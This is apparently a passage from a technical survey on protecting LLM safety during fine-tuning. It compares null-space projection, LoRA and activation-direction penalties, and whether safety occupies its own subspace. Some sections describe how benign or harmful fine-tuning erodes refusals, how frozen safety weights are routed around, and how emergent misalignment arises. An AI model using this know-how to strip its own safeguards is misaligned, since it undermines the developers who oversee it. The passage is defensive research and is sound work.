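| Benchmark | Llama3-8B: before | Llama3-8B: NSPO | Qwen2.5-7B: before | Qwen2.5-7B: NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, harmful answers | 7.5 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 0.5 |
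| SORRY-Bench, harmful answers | 34.2 | 16.8 | 41.9 | 19.5 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| GSM8K | 75.4 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 96.2 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.4 | 13.4 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

The largest loss was 2.9 points, for Llama on AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval compares each answer with one from Alpaca-7B, a much weaker model, so both models win almost every comparison and the test may miss moderate damage.

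NSPO needs fairly little data. Niu and colleagues used about 11,000 safety examples, 40% of the available set, and found that using the full set made almost no difference. NSPO uses the 1,000 general examples only to build the projector.

In the paper's ablation, training with neither the penalty nor the projection made the model safe but reduced its general ability. Adding the KL penalty preserved ability but lost much of the safety, while the projection preserved both. The comparison uses only one penalty weight, reported as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another. Testing a range of weights would show whether the projection beats a well-tuned penalty. Testing a random projector of the same rank would show whether the protection comes from the chosen directions or just from restricting the update.

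### DNAlign: projecting signals while the model runs

*DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's activations while it writes, without changing its weights. A small network trained on human preference data estimates the quality of the finished answer. For each new word, DNAlign optimizes a control signal u to raise this estimate, using 100 steps of gradient ascent and a penalty on large signals. It then removes the part of u that lies along the main directions of the model's final-layer activations on 20,000 neutral prompts, and adds the rest to the model's activations.

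The paper presents this as a null-space constraint that protects neutral knowledge, but orthogonality does much less for an added signal than for a weight change. If o is the final activation and W turns it into scores for the next word, the new scores are

W(o + u) = Wo + Wu

The second term does not vanish just because u is orthogonal to o. For example, if o is (1, 0) and one row of W is (2, 3), the score is 2. Adding the signal u = (0, 1), which is orthogonal to o, raises the score to 5.

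*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method, avoids this problem by adding a signal Δh to the activation h, where Δ is a learned matrix. It restricts Δ to the null space of activations from harmless prompts, so the signal is zero for them, then fits Δ so that harmful prompts produce a signal towards refusal. For example, if a harmless activation is h = (1, 0) and a row of Δ is (0, 3), that entry of the signal is zero, so the corresponding entry of h stays the same. As with other null-space methods, this holds only approximately on new prompts. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) found that AlphaSteer gave a worse trade-off between safety and ability than its own rival method, most clearly on Qwen 2.5 7B.

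DNAlign improved the answers according to a reward model, which estimates how much people would like them. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, the average reward for Vicuna-7B rose from 0.14 to 1.23, compared with 0.96 for RE-Control, an earlier method that also adds control signals. On mostly harmless prompts, it rose from 0.39 to 1.08, so DNAlign clearly changed the answers to harmless prompts too. That change may be an improvement, but it is not evidence that the projection preserves neutral behaviour. Dang and colleagues measure ability by word overlap with reference answers, variety of wording and an overall quality score from another model. Tests of mathematics or factual knowledge would be more informative.

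### Gradients or inputs: what each choice protects

OGPSA protects the average loss on each of its two reference datasets, and only to first order. The answer to one reference question can therefore get worse if another improves, and an ability missing from both datasets has no direct protection. NSPO aims to preserve every output of a layer on each recorded input, which is a much stronger requirement.

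Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches directly in supervised training on Qwen by replacing OGPSA with Gradient Projection Memory, which protects layer inputs as NSPO does. Plain training averaged 53.7% on general ability and 85.4% on safety, Gradient Projection Memory averaged 54.5% and 83.6%, and OGPSA averaged 55.7% and 83.1%. The stronger requirement of protecting layer inputs therefore did not preserve general ability better in this comparison, which covers only one configuration of each method.

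OGPSA needs only 400 examples to compute its loss gradients, but each gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, and the method must keep recomputing them. NSPO computes its projectors once. Its training steps took only 5% to 8% longer than those of GRPO without the KL penalty, and it was faster than GRPO with the penalty. These percentages are not directly comparable with OGPSA's, because reinforcement learning steps are already slow.

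Both methods project the gradient before the optimiser rescales it, the order that brought back forgetting in Saha and Roy's Atari experiments.

### Does general ability leave room for safety?

OGPSA may succeed with two directions because training on refusals does much of its damage along a few directions. This is more likely than general ability occupying only two dimensions, and it would also explain why mathematics problems could protect SimpleQA scores. OGPSA refreshes its directions every five steps, so preference training goes through about 16 pairs, but even 32 directions are very few compared with more than 7 billion weights. Safety training with more varied data might do damage along many more directions.

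Niu and colleagues do not report how many directions NSPO's null space contains, which is the important number for this method. An exact null space may not exist, for the same reason as in GuardSpace. DNAlign has the same problem. If its 20,000 prompts span all 4,096 dimensions of the activations, projecting out all their directions would reduce every control signal to zero, though Dang and colleagues treat having more prompts than dimensions as an advantage. How many directions remain for the control signal depends on how many they protect, a number they choose by cross-validation and do not state.

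Even a small null space can allow updates in many dimensions. Suppose general inputs occupy 95% of the 4,096 input directions of a layer with 4,096 outputs. The remaining 205 directions still allow changes in about 840,000 dimensions of weight space, compared with 65,536 trainable parameters for LoRA of rank 8. The main constraint is the share of a harmful prompt's activation that lies in those 205 directions, which may be small because harmful prompts consist mostly of ordinary words. If it is 1% of the activation's squared length, the smallest update that produces a given change in the layer's output has ten times the norm it would have without the projection.

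NSPO's safety results suggest that enough of the gradient remained after projection, if training stayed inside the null space. Niu and colleagues' plots show that activations on general prompts still shifted, about as much as under the KL penalty. This could be because the prompts were outside the recorded set, or because updates leaked through small eigenvalues or the optimiser. Measuring ΔWK after training would show how well the constraint held.

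The choice of projector also made little difference. Qwen scored 83.2% on GSM8K with a projector built only from programming data and 82.9% with one built only from mathematics. Raising the eigenvalue cut-off from 0.0005 to 0.05 changed the MMLU score by at most 0.1 points and the safety scores only slightly. Different abilities may share most of their input directions, which would help a small sample protect many of them. But few eigenvalues may lie between the two cut-offs, in which case raising the cut-off barely changed the null space. Abilities very different from those in the recorded data, such as writing in a rare language, could still depend on directions that NSPO leaves unprotected, and its benchmarks would not detect the damage.

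## Measurements of whether safety has a subspace of its own

Safe LoRA, AsFT and CSULoRA all rely on the directions in which safety training moved the weights, which makes sense only if those directions relate to safety in particular. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on five chat models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and three from Qwen 2.5. They found no subspace that captured safety without also capturing general learning.

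Other results seem to contradict this, but they can all be correct because the measurements concern different subspaces. LoRA safety training barely changes a model's main weight directions, and refusals seem to depend on a few per cent of the components of the weights.

### Two candidate subspaces

Ponkshe and colleagues built one subspace from the alignment displacement. Because that displacement also reflects ordinary instruction training, they built a second from safety training alone, by fine-tuning base models on the safe answers in BeaverTails and subtracting the base weights. They applied singular value decomposition to each matrix of weight differences, which ranks directions by how far training moved the weights along them. The first k directions formed the candidate subspace, with k ranging from 1% to 99% of the total.

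Any projection shrinks an update, which can reduce harm whatever the subspace contains. The experiments therefore include two control subspaces of the same dimension. One is spanned by k directions chosen at random from the same decomposition, and the other by k directions from a matrix of random numbers.

The second candidate is a poor guide to where safety lies, because the safety training behind it lowered the harmful score of the Llama-2-7B base model only from 4.27 to 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.74 for the developer's chat version. The numbers below therefore come from the alignment displacement, but Ponkshe and colleagues saw the same pattern with both subspaces and in a small Llama model that they made safer with DPO.

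### Keeping the subspace, then removing it

In the first experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each chat model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. They then kept only the part of each update that lay inside the subspace, added it back to the chat model and tested the result. If the subspace were specific to safety, the harmful update, but not the mathematics update, should keep more of its effect there than in a random subspace.

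The table shows the results of keeping half of the directions. "Top half" means the leading directions of the displacement, and "random half" means directions from the random matrix. Accuracy on GSM8K is in per cent, and the harmful score runs from 1 to 5.

| Model | GSM8K: chat model | Full update | Top half | Random half | Harmful score: chat model | Full update | Top half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
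| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 47 | 61 | 55 | 53 | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 61 | 72 | 65 | 64 | 1.47 | 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74 | 81 | 76 | 75 | 1.30 | 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13 | 36 | 25 | 22 | 2.80 | 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20 | 30 | 26 | 25 | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

The top half preserved more of both effects than the random half did, although the updates had not moved further in its directions. The share of an update's energy that each subspace kept grew in proportion to its number of directions, whether the subspace came from the displacement or from random numbers, and whether the update was useful or harmful. The same amount of movement had more effect along the displacement's leading directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model's behaviour is generally sensitive to these directions.

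The paper describes the two effects as equal, but its scores suggest a difference. In Llama-2-7B, the top half preserved 52% of the rise in the harmful score, and the random half preserved 25%. For the gain in mathematics, they preserved 60% and 50%. The advantage of the top half was larger for harm than for mathematics in four of the five models, and about the same in Llama-3.2-1B. The displacement may therefore be somewhat richer in safety-related directions than a random subspace, without being specific to safety. This is only a hint, because accuracy and harmful scores are on different scales, the accuracies are rounded and there are no error bars.

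The comparison with random directions counts against methods that keep updates inside the displacement's subspace. Projecting the harmful update onto the top half was a weaker defence than projecting it onto a random half. The top half reduced Llama-2-7B's harmful score from 3.41 to 2.61, while the random half reduced it to 2.15.

The second experiment instead removed the subspace from the update produced by training on a mixture of mathematics and 20% harmful examples. Projecting out the displacement's leading directions lowered both the harmful score and accuracy. If the harmful part of the update lay mainly in those directions, the harmful score should have fallen with little loss of accuracy. Removing them lowered accuracy more than removing random directions did and reduced the harmful score at about the same rate, so the displacement was a worse choice of subspace to avoid than a random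 one.

Ponkshe and colleagues show these removal results only as curves. According to the caption, the scores they print for the mixed data come from keeping the subspace, which fits the way the scores rise as the subspace grows. In Llama-2-7B, keeping the top half gave a harmful score of 2.15, the same as keeping a random half, so the extra harm from the first experiment had disappeared. In the three Qwen models, keeping the top half was still slightly more harmful than keeping a random half.

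Incoherence seems unlikely to explain the drop in harmful answers, because accuracy on MMLU stayed within about a point at every setting in the two smaller Qwen models. Blanket refusal also seems unlikely, since these models turned down only 3% to 6% of harmless requests. Ponkshe and colleagues also applied the projections to one layer at a time in the smallest Qwen model and found no layer where they could separate safety from mathematical ability.

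### Overlap between updates

Even if the displacement's leading directions are not specific to safety, some other subspace might be. The third experiment looks for one by comparing updates directly. For each of two updates, take the smallest number of leading directions that accounts for a chosen share of its energy. Let the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ be these directions, k₁ and k₂ in number. The mode subspace overlap is

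overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where the numerator is the sum of the squared inner products between every direction in the first set and every direction in the second. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 if the smaller lies entirely inside the larger. For random subspaces of a d-dimensional space, it averages max(k₁, k₂)/d.

For example, if the first update uses axes 1 and 2 of a four-dimensional space and the second uses axes 1 and 3, they share one direction out of two, so their overlap is 0.5. Two random two-dimensional subspaces of that space would also have an average overlap of 2/4 = 0.5, so an overlap means little without a comparison to chance.

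Ponkshe and colleagues measured the overlap between three updates: the alignment displacement, the harmful update and the mathematics update. Safety training and harmful training change refusals in opposite directions, but the measure ignores signs, so the alignment displacement and the harmful update should overlap more than the other pairs if both work through the same safety subspace. All the pairs overlapped more than chance would predict, but the largest overlap was between the harmful and mathematics updates. The alignment displacement and the harmful update did not have the largest overlap in any layer of any of the five models.

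However, the comparison is not quite even, because the harmful and mathematics updates both started from the same chat model and used the same short training recipe, while the displacement came from the developer's much longer training of the base model. Sharing a starting point could make two updates overlap regardless of their content. Measuring the overlap between two unrelated harmless updates from the same chat model would show how large this effect is.

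The overlap also weights every direction in a subspace equally. If two updates share one direction out of 500, that direction adds only 0.002 to their overlap, even if it controls most refusals. The experiment is good evidence against a large shared safety subspace, but it could miss a very small one.

### Overlap between activations

In the fourth experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether harmful prompts produce activations in a region of their own. They ran 5,000 mathematics prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful collections through the chat models and their fine-tuned versions. At each layer, they recorded the activation at the last generated token, then measured the overlap between the main directions of the activations for each pair of collections. The two harmful collections did not consistently overlap more with each other than with mathematics. The result was the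 same when they used activations from earlier tokens, and when they replaced the mathematics prompts with harmless prompts chosen to test refusals.

Harmful and harmless activations can still be distinguishable when their leading directions nearly coincide. Suppose harmful prompts give activations near (10, 1) and harmless ones near (10, −1). The leading directions of the two sets have an inner product of 0.98 and an overlap of 0.96, yet the sign of the second entry separates the sets perfectly. Real activations seem to behave somewhat like this. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, trained a linear classifier on each attention head of Llama-2-7B-Chat to distinguish harmful from harmless instructions. More than half of the classifiers exceeded 95% accuracy.

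A small difference of this kind can also control behaviour. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied how the activations of Llama 3 8B shifted when the model learned to refuse jailbreaks. One dominant direction governed refusal, and several smaller orthogonal directions represented other features. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions exist in a given model at a given layer, but they dispute the stronger claim that the directions form a stable subspace that is specific to safety and survives further training. Methods such as SaLoRA need at least part of that claim to be true, because they compute their directions once and rely on them throughout fine-tuning.

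### LoRA safety updates and the model's main directions

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (October 2025), Mou, Zhou and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite result. They trained chat models to refuse harmful requests using about 4,000 safety examples and no general data. With LoRA, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of unsafe answers on a set of jailbreaks fell from 18.3% to 0.45%, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 54.5% to 53.5%. Full fine-tuning on the same examples cut unsafe answers to 0.05% but reduced MMLU accuracy to 9.3%. That is well below chance, and Mou and colleagues observed that models trained this way often refused harmless questions.

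They attribute the difference to orthogonality. For each layer, they computed the inner products between the eight leading input directions of the safety update and the eight leading input directions of the original weights, and used the largest of the 64 as their measure of similarity. In the matrices with the highest similarity, it was typically below 0.1 for LoRA, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

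A value below 0.1 is close to what would occur by chance. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, the largest of 64 inner products between random directions would be around 0.04, and the largest across a few hundred matrices would be around 0.06. LoRA updates therefore seem to overlap with the main weight directions about as little as random updates would, while full fine-tuning moved along those directions much more than would be expected by chance.

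These figures cannot be compared with the mode subspace overlap, because an update with the lower similarity could have the higher overlap. If every inner product is below 0.1, the overlap is below 64 × 0.01 / 8 = 0.08. If the largest is 0.4, the overlap is at least 0.16 / 8 = 0.02.

Eight directions also cover all of a rank-8 LoRA update but may miss much of an update from full fine-tuning. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured the stable rank of a full safety update to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and found it was between 40 and 100 in most layers. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one squared, and it roughly counts the directions that matter.

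An update can be orthogonal to the weights' main directions and still harm general ability. Suppose a layer triples the first entry of its input and leaves the second unchanged, so that its main input direction is (1, 0). An update that responds only to (0, 1) is orthogonal to this direction, but it still changes the layer's output for any harmless prompt whose input has a non-zero second entry. Protecting general ability therefore depends on which directions harmless inputs use, and these need not be the ones that the weights amplify most. Mou and colleagues have more direct evidence. Their LoRA training changed the model's activations less on harmless instructions and more on jailbreaks than full fine-tuning did.

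LoRA adapters trained on finance and programming examples were more similar to the model's main directions than the safety adapter was, and did more damage to general performance. Safety may therefore be easier to add separately than some other skills. But each comparison is between an adapter and the original weights, so it does not show whether the safety adapter uses different directions from the finance or programming adapter.

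Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA of rank 1, a single direction per adapted matrix, gave the best or nearly the best balance between refusals and reasoning. But when they applied LoRA to an ordinary instruction-tuned model, it no longer prevented the loss of ability. Mou and colleagues succeeded on that same kind of model, so it remains unclear when LoRA is enough.

Even the rank-1 result shows only that a few directions are enough to add refusals. Further training could remove them along other directions. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates from safety training and harmful training, and found no sign that the two change the model along the same directions.

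### Refusals in a small part of the weights

Wei and colleagues looked for safety in the existing weights of two Llama-2 chat models instead of in updates. They ranked the components of each weight matrix by how much they contributed to the layer's output, once for refusals and once for ordinary answers. The components most important for refusals also mattered for general ability, so removing them damaged both. The researchers found a part that mattered mainly for safety only after subtracting everything that ordinary answers used. Removing this part, about 2.5% of the components, eliminated most of the models' refusals but reduced general ability only slightly.

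This is compatible with the experiments on the alignment displacement. Ponkshe and colleagues tested the displacement's leading directions without first subtracting those that general ability also uses. Wei and colleagues' result suggests that safety and general ability are most mixed in the leading directions, and that anything specific to safety lies in what remains after the subtraction. Wei and colleagues also measured the overlap between refusal and general-ability components, using nearly the same formula as the mode subspace overlap. The overlap was lower in the layers that process each word separately than in the attention layers, so a method that protects only the former might interfere less with learning.

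Freezing the safety-critical part of a model does not necessarily keep the model safe, even when that part can be found. Wei and colleagues froze the individual weights most important for refusals and fine-tuned the rest on everyday instructions from Alpaca. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the model answered 94% of harmful requests, whether none or 48% of the weights were frozen. With 67% frozen, it still answered 89%. Freezing helped only when the model was fine-tuned on ten examples. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights. If so, a method that only stops the weights from moving along a safety subspace would give weak protection, even if the subspace were identified perfectly.

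### Which defences need a separate safety subspace

The results of Ponkshe and Mou appear to conflict because Ponkshe and colleagues compared updates with each other, while Mou and colleagues compared them with the original weights. Both results can hold at once. For example, if the main direction of the original weights is (1, 0, 0), and safety, harmful and mathematics training all move the weights along (0, 1, 0), then each update is orthogonal to the original weights, as Mou and colleagues found for safety. The updates also overlap completely with each other, which is an extreme version of what Ponkshe and colleagues found.

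The two studies also examine different parts of a layer's update. Mou and colleagues compare input directions, which determine what the update responds to, whereas the formulas in Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments on weights use output directions, which determine how the update changes the layer's output. Two updates could respond to quite different prompts and still change a layer's output in the same direction.

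The negative result applies most directly to Safe LoRA, AsFT and CSULoRA. It undermines the explanation for why they work more than their benchmark scores. None of the experiments reproduces these methods exactly, because Safe LoRA leaves many matrices alone and weights directions unequally, and CSULoRA restricts both sides of a layer. But these methods shrink updates, and shrinking an update reduces harm even when the subspace is random. Tests of these methods should therefore include a random subspace of the same size as a control before crediting the displacement with the improvement.

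Ponkshe and colleagues did not test null-space methods such as GuardSpace, by Zhang and colleagues. An exact null-space constraint in every layer preserves the response to the recorded harmful prompts even if other tasks use the same input directions, so the protection does not require safety to have a subspace of its own. However, how much the constraint limits learning depends on whether other tasks share those directions. The overlap between activations in the fourth experiment suggests that the limitation could be considerable, although that experiment used one token per prompt and not all the inputs to each layer.

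Kim and colleagues accept that safety is spread over many directions in the original weights, so they change coordinates. In one test, a safety-trained Llama-2-7B had an average attack success rate of 53.8% after fine-tuning. Freezing the 10% of original weights most important for safety reduced this to 34.0%, and freezing half of them reduced it to 18.4%. Freezing only 10% in coordinates built from the inputs of harmful prompts reduced it to 14.7%. Those inputs therefore contain useful information about what to protect.

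The negative result also does not apply to gradient surgery methods such as SafeGrad, because they recompute the safety gradient during training and do not assume that one fixed subspace contains safety. It applies partly to SaLoRA, because SaLoRA's fixed directions constrain only the adapter's output. SaLoRA depends more than GuardSpace on having found the directions that matter for safety.

The controls that Ponkshe and colleagues used could also largely settle whether null-space methods preserve refusals because they use harmful prompts. One could compare the null space of harmful prompts with one of the same size built from harmless prompts, and with a random subspace of that size. In unlearning, Chen and colleagues found that a random subspace preserved far less of the retained knowledge than one built from data. If the null space of harmful prompts preserved refusals no better than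 either control, the protection would come from restricting the update in general, not from the choice of prompts.

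## Fine-tuning experiments that block or penalise a direction

Overlap measurements show which directions training uses, but not which of them change behaviour. Researchers can test this more directly by choosing a direction in advance, blocking or penalising movement along it during fine-tuning, and comparing the resulting model with one fine-tuned without the restriction. If the restricted model is safer and still learns the task, movement along that direction probably contributed to the harm.

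A further run should block a random direction, to check whether any restriction would have helped. This control is weak on its own because, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts for on average 1/4,096 of the squared length of a change, so blocking it alters almost nothing. A stricter control would block a direction that accounts for as much of the change as the chosen one but has no known link to safety.

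Most of these experiments use directions in the model's activations rather than its weights. An early example, *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025), found that the activation direction governing refusals drifts during instruction tuning and proposed a projection constraint, ProCon, to limit the drift.

### The reversion direction

Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, derive their direction from the model's training history. They hypothesise that a large early training phase creates the model's dominant behaviour, and that later safety training moves the model only a short distance away from it. Further fine-tuning, even on harmless data, may then move the model part of the way back towards that behaviour.

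The reversion direction, v_rev, points from the later model back towards a "witness" of the dominant behaviour. Poppi and Lukas use the witness as a proxy for the earlier state, which they do not claim to observe directly. A refusal direction, by contrast, usually comes from comparing activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

During benign fine-tuning, the cosine between the shift in activations and v_rev was 0.43 after one update and 0.65 by step 20. The squared cosine gives the share of the shift's squared length that lay along v_rev, which rose from 18% to 42%. In all 24 combinations of run and step, the cosine exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions. That threshold is low, about 0.04 in 4,096 dimensions, and real activation shifts tend to share a few strong directions whatever their cause.

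The blocking experiment is better evidence. Blocking movement along v_rev reduced the harmful score from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss of task performance. It also changed the cosine at step 100 from 0.65 to −0.21. A perfect block would leave a cosine of zero, so the negative value means the restricted model drifted slightly the opposite way, which may account for some of the benefit. The random directions were a baseline for the cosines, and that comparison doesn't show that blocking v_rev works better than blocking another direction with an equal share of the drift.

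Poppi and Lukas say that v_rev explains and partly controls the early stage of reversion, but is not "the unique safety direction". The remaining 8.5% could come from other routes, though some of it may have been present before fine-tuning.

### Removing directions from the activations

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) lists it among the methods that constrain a model's internal representations during training. It removes chosen directions from the activations while the model trains, so that the model cannot learn through them. Each activation is multiplied by I − UUᵀ, where the columns of U are an orthonormal basis for the removed directions, and backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same matrix. The gradient therefore has no component along these directions at that point in the network, so the loss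 does not favour writing anything along them there.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this kind of projection on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. To find the directions, Nadaf ran each answer through a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The answer was the same both times, so the difference in activations reflected the described speaker. Singular value decomposition of these differences gave a small "persona" subspace, which Nadaf fixed before any fine-tuning.

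The table gives the percentage of answers that were broadly misaligned. The runs that restricted gradients trained fewer weight matrices, so they have their own control without the restriction.

| Restriction during fine-tuning | With restriction | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Persona subspace removed from activations | 0.0 | 27.7 |
| Random subspace removed from activations | 27.5 | 27.7 |
| Persona subspace projected out of weight gradients | 26.6 | 26.7 |
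| Only the part of weight gradients inside the persona subspace kept | 11.5 | 26.7 |

Adding the persona subspace to the original model's activations raised misalignment from zero to 45.4%, while a random vector of the same length had no effect. The subspace can therefore produce the behaviour as well as prevent it. The random subspace in the table had the same dimension as the persona subspace, but Nadaf did not match the two on how much of the activations they carried. Misalignment was still 0.0% when the persona subspace's overlap with the model's ordinary assistant behaviour was removed before projection, which is evidence against the explanation that the projection worked by damaging that behaviour.

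The projection also removed the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach. The score for bad advice in the trained subject fell from 0.902 to zero. The drop is partly an artefact of the measurement, because the same judgement of alignment determines both scores, but the result still does not show that the intervention was selective.

### The Safety-Direction Penalty

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, studied models that became less safe after training on harmless mathematics, code and other reasoning problems. They paired 520 harmful prompts with a standard refusal and with a compliant answer, ran both versions through the original model, and averaged the difference in activations at the last token. Scaled to length one, this gives a safety direction Ŝ for each layer. The displacement along it is

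d = ⟨h_tuned − h_original, Ŝ⟩

and the training loss becomes

L = L_task + γ × (average of d² over the selected layers)

Because the penalty is squared, it applies equally to movement towards refusal and movement away from it. Zhu and colleagues selected layers where fine-tuning had changed activations more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and set γ to 0.5.

The table shows results in per cent for two Qwen2.5 models. HEx-PHI measures harmful answers, so lower is better. SafetyBench tests safety knowledge, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

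| Model and training | HEx-PHI | SafetyBench | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, original | 10.0 | 69.1 | 29.7 | 4.2 |
| 3B, reasoning training | 20.3 | 57.9 | 28.6 | 5.8 |
| 3B, reasoning training with penalty | 10.0 | 69.6 | 25.9 | 3.8 |
| 7B, original | 13.3 | 79.5 | 33.3 | 10.4 |
| 7B, reasoning training | 25.3 | 76.5 | 35.7 | 10.8 |
| 7B, reasoning training with penalty | 11.3 | 79.4 | 31.3 | 15.0 |

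The penalty brought harmful answers back to about their original level, but GPQA scores ended below those of the original models. The recovery also looks less complete in the individual answers. With the penalty, 181 of the 3B model's 300 answers to harmful prompts were repetitive loops, which all counted as refusals even though 56 of them contained some harmful content.

The 7B model became safer mainly by reasoning less. With the penalty, the share of its answers that began with a long reasoning trace fell from 60% to 18%. Of these, 42% were harmful, compared with 39% without the penalty. A prompt that makes the model reason at length might therefore bring back much of the harm.

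The strength of the penalty also has no clear effect. On the 3B model, the rate of harmful answers was 7.7% at γ = 0.01, 18.0% at 0.1, 10.0% at 0.5 and 13.3% at 5. Judging the same answers again changed the rate by only slightly more than one percentage point, so judge error does not explain this variation, but differences between training runs might. Zhu and colleagues report no run that penalises a random direction, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depends on Ŝ.

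The results depended heavily on which layers were penalised. In the 3B model, penalising layers 20 to 26 almost eliminated average displacement in those layers but not in later ones, and harmful answers fell only to 18.7%. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 produced the result in the table. In the 7B model, penalising layers 15 to 19 was enough, and extending the penalty to layer 23 raised harmful answers from 11.3% to 19.3%.

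Zhu and colleagues attribute that rise to displacement moving into layer 24, where it grew from −2.7 to −5.9. But displacement in that layer was −19.3 without any penalty, and the wider penalty also halved displacement in the last three layers. The model became more harmful even though its overall displacement along the safety direction Ŝ fell, so this displacement does not reliably predict behaviour.

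### A one-sided penalty on selected features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu choose their directions by testing what they do. Working with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they used a sparse autoencoder to find features whose activation changed when the model became misaligned. They then kept features that could cause misalignment when added to the original model and reduce it when subtracted from the misaligned one. This left 20 features at layer 20. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

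max(0, z_tuned − z_original)²

where z is the feature's activation. If it was originally 2, a rise to 5 costs 9 and a fall to 1 costs nothing. Features that fall with misalignment have the opposite penalty.

After a model was fine-tuned for one pass on bad financial advice, 40% of its answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned. A moderate penalty cut this to 21%. A penalty 100 times as strong cut it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. Freezing all layers after layer 20 worked better, with 3% of answers misaligned and hardly any extra incoherence.

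Penalising the same 20 features also reduced misalignment when the training data covered other subjects. Across six subjects, one setting reduced misalignment by an average of 93%, while performance on the trained task fell by about 4% in relative terms. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tried penalising random features and features chosen only because they had changed the most. These controls reduced misalignment only partially or not at all, which is good evidence that the causal tests picked out relevant features.

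### Blocking, penalising and steering

Interventions on the same direction can have very different effects. Suppose the weights add an amount c along an unwanted direction, and an outside signal adds a further amount s during training only. If a total of 1 fits the training data best, the loss is ½(c + s − 1)². The table shows the final value of c when it starts at zero.

| Intervention during training | Final c |
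|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Direction removed from activations | 0 |
| Penalty of γc², with γ = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steering towards the trait, s = 1 | 0 |
| Steering away from the trait, s = −1 | 2 |

Removing the direction leaves c at zero because the loss no longer depends on it. A penalty is traded off against the training loss, so c still moves if the data favours the change strongly enough. Steering away from the direction during training backfires because the weights learn to compensate for the steering, which is later removed. Nadaf cites an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model in which steering away from a persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%.

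Removing a direction deletes all the information the model already encoded along it, including information it needs for other purposes. Penalising change along the direction preserves this information, and a one-sided penalty also permits movement towards safer behaviour. This may be why Ustaomeroglu and Qu preserved performance on the narrow task while Nadaf's projection eliminated it, though their models, directions and scoring also differed.

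### Weight directions and activation directions

A weight direction, such as the alignment displacement that Yang and colleagues use in AsFT, describes a change to the model that applies to every input. An activation direction describes an effect on particular inputs, regardless of which weights produce it. Blocking one may not block the other, because changes in earlier layers can alter a layer's output even when its own weights stay fixed, as Peng and colleagues argued when they proposed CWAC.

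This could explain why projecting the persona subspace out of the weight gradients had no effect. Another reason, according to Nadaf, is that the activation directions, when applied to the weights, barely overlap with the directions in which fine-tuning moves the weights. Blocking weight directions taken from real misaligned models did reduce the preference for misaligned answers, by 0.54 on a log-probability scale, compared with 0.15 for a random subspace. It also greatly reduced the model's ability to play a bad character when asked.

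The last row of Nadaf's table is harder to explain, because keeping weight updates inside the persona subspace reduced misalignment much more than keeping them out of it. But the model confined to the subspace also learned less of the narrow task, scoring 0.507 compared with 0.902 for the unrestricted model, so it may be less misaligned because it changed less.

A weakness of activation constraints is that they apply only to the inputs used in training. Zhu and colleagues compute their penalty on reasoning examples and argue that it must carry over to harmful prompts, because a LoRA update ΔW is the same for every input. But the update's effect, ΔWx, depends on x, as in null-space projection, so the penalty need not carry over. It did in the 7B model, where average displacement on harmful prompts in the penalised layers went from −7.1 to almost zero.

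### How one direction can matter when there are others

These results are compatible with Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that safety has no separate linear subspace, because a direction can account for much of the harm in one training run even if other directions could also produce it and the direction is not specific to safety.

Suppose training lowers a loss of ½(3x + y − 1)², where 3x + y is the amount of some harmful behaviour and both x and y start at zero. Changes in x account for 90% of the initial progress. With a learning rate of 0.01, the behaviour reaches 88% of its final level after 20 steps. Blocking x reduces this to 18%, so x clearly matters, but after 200 steps the blocked model reaches 87% through y alone.

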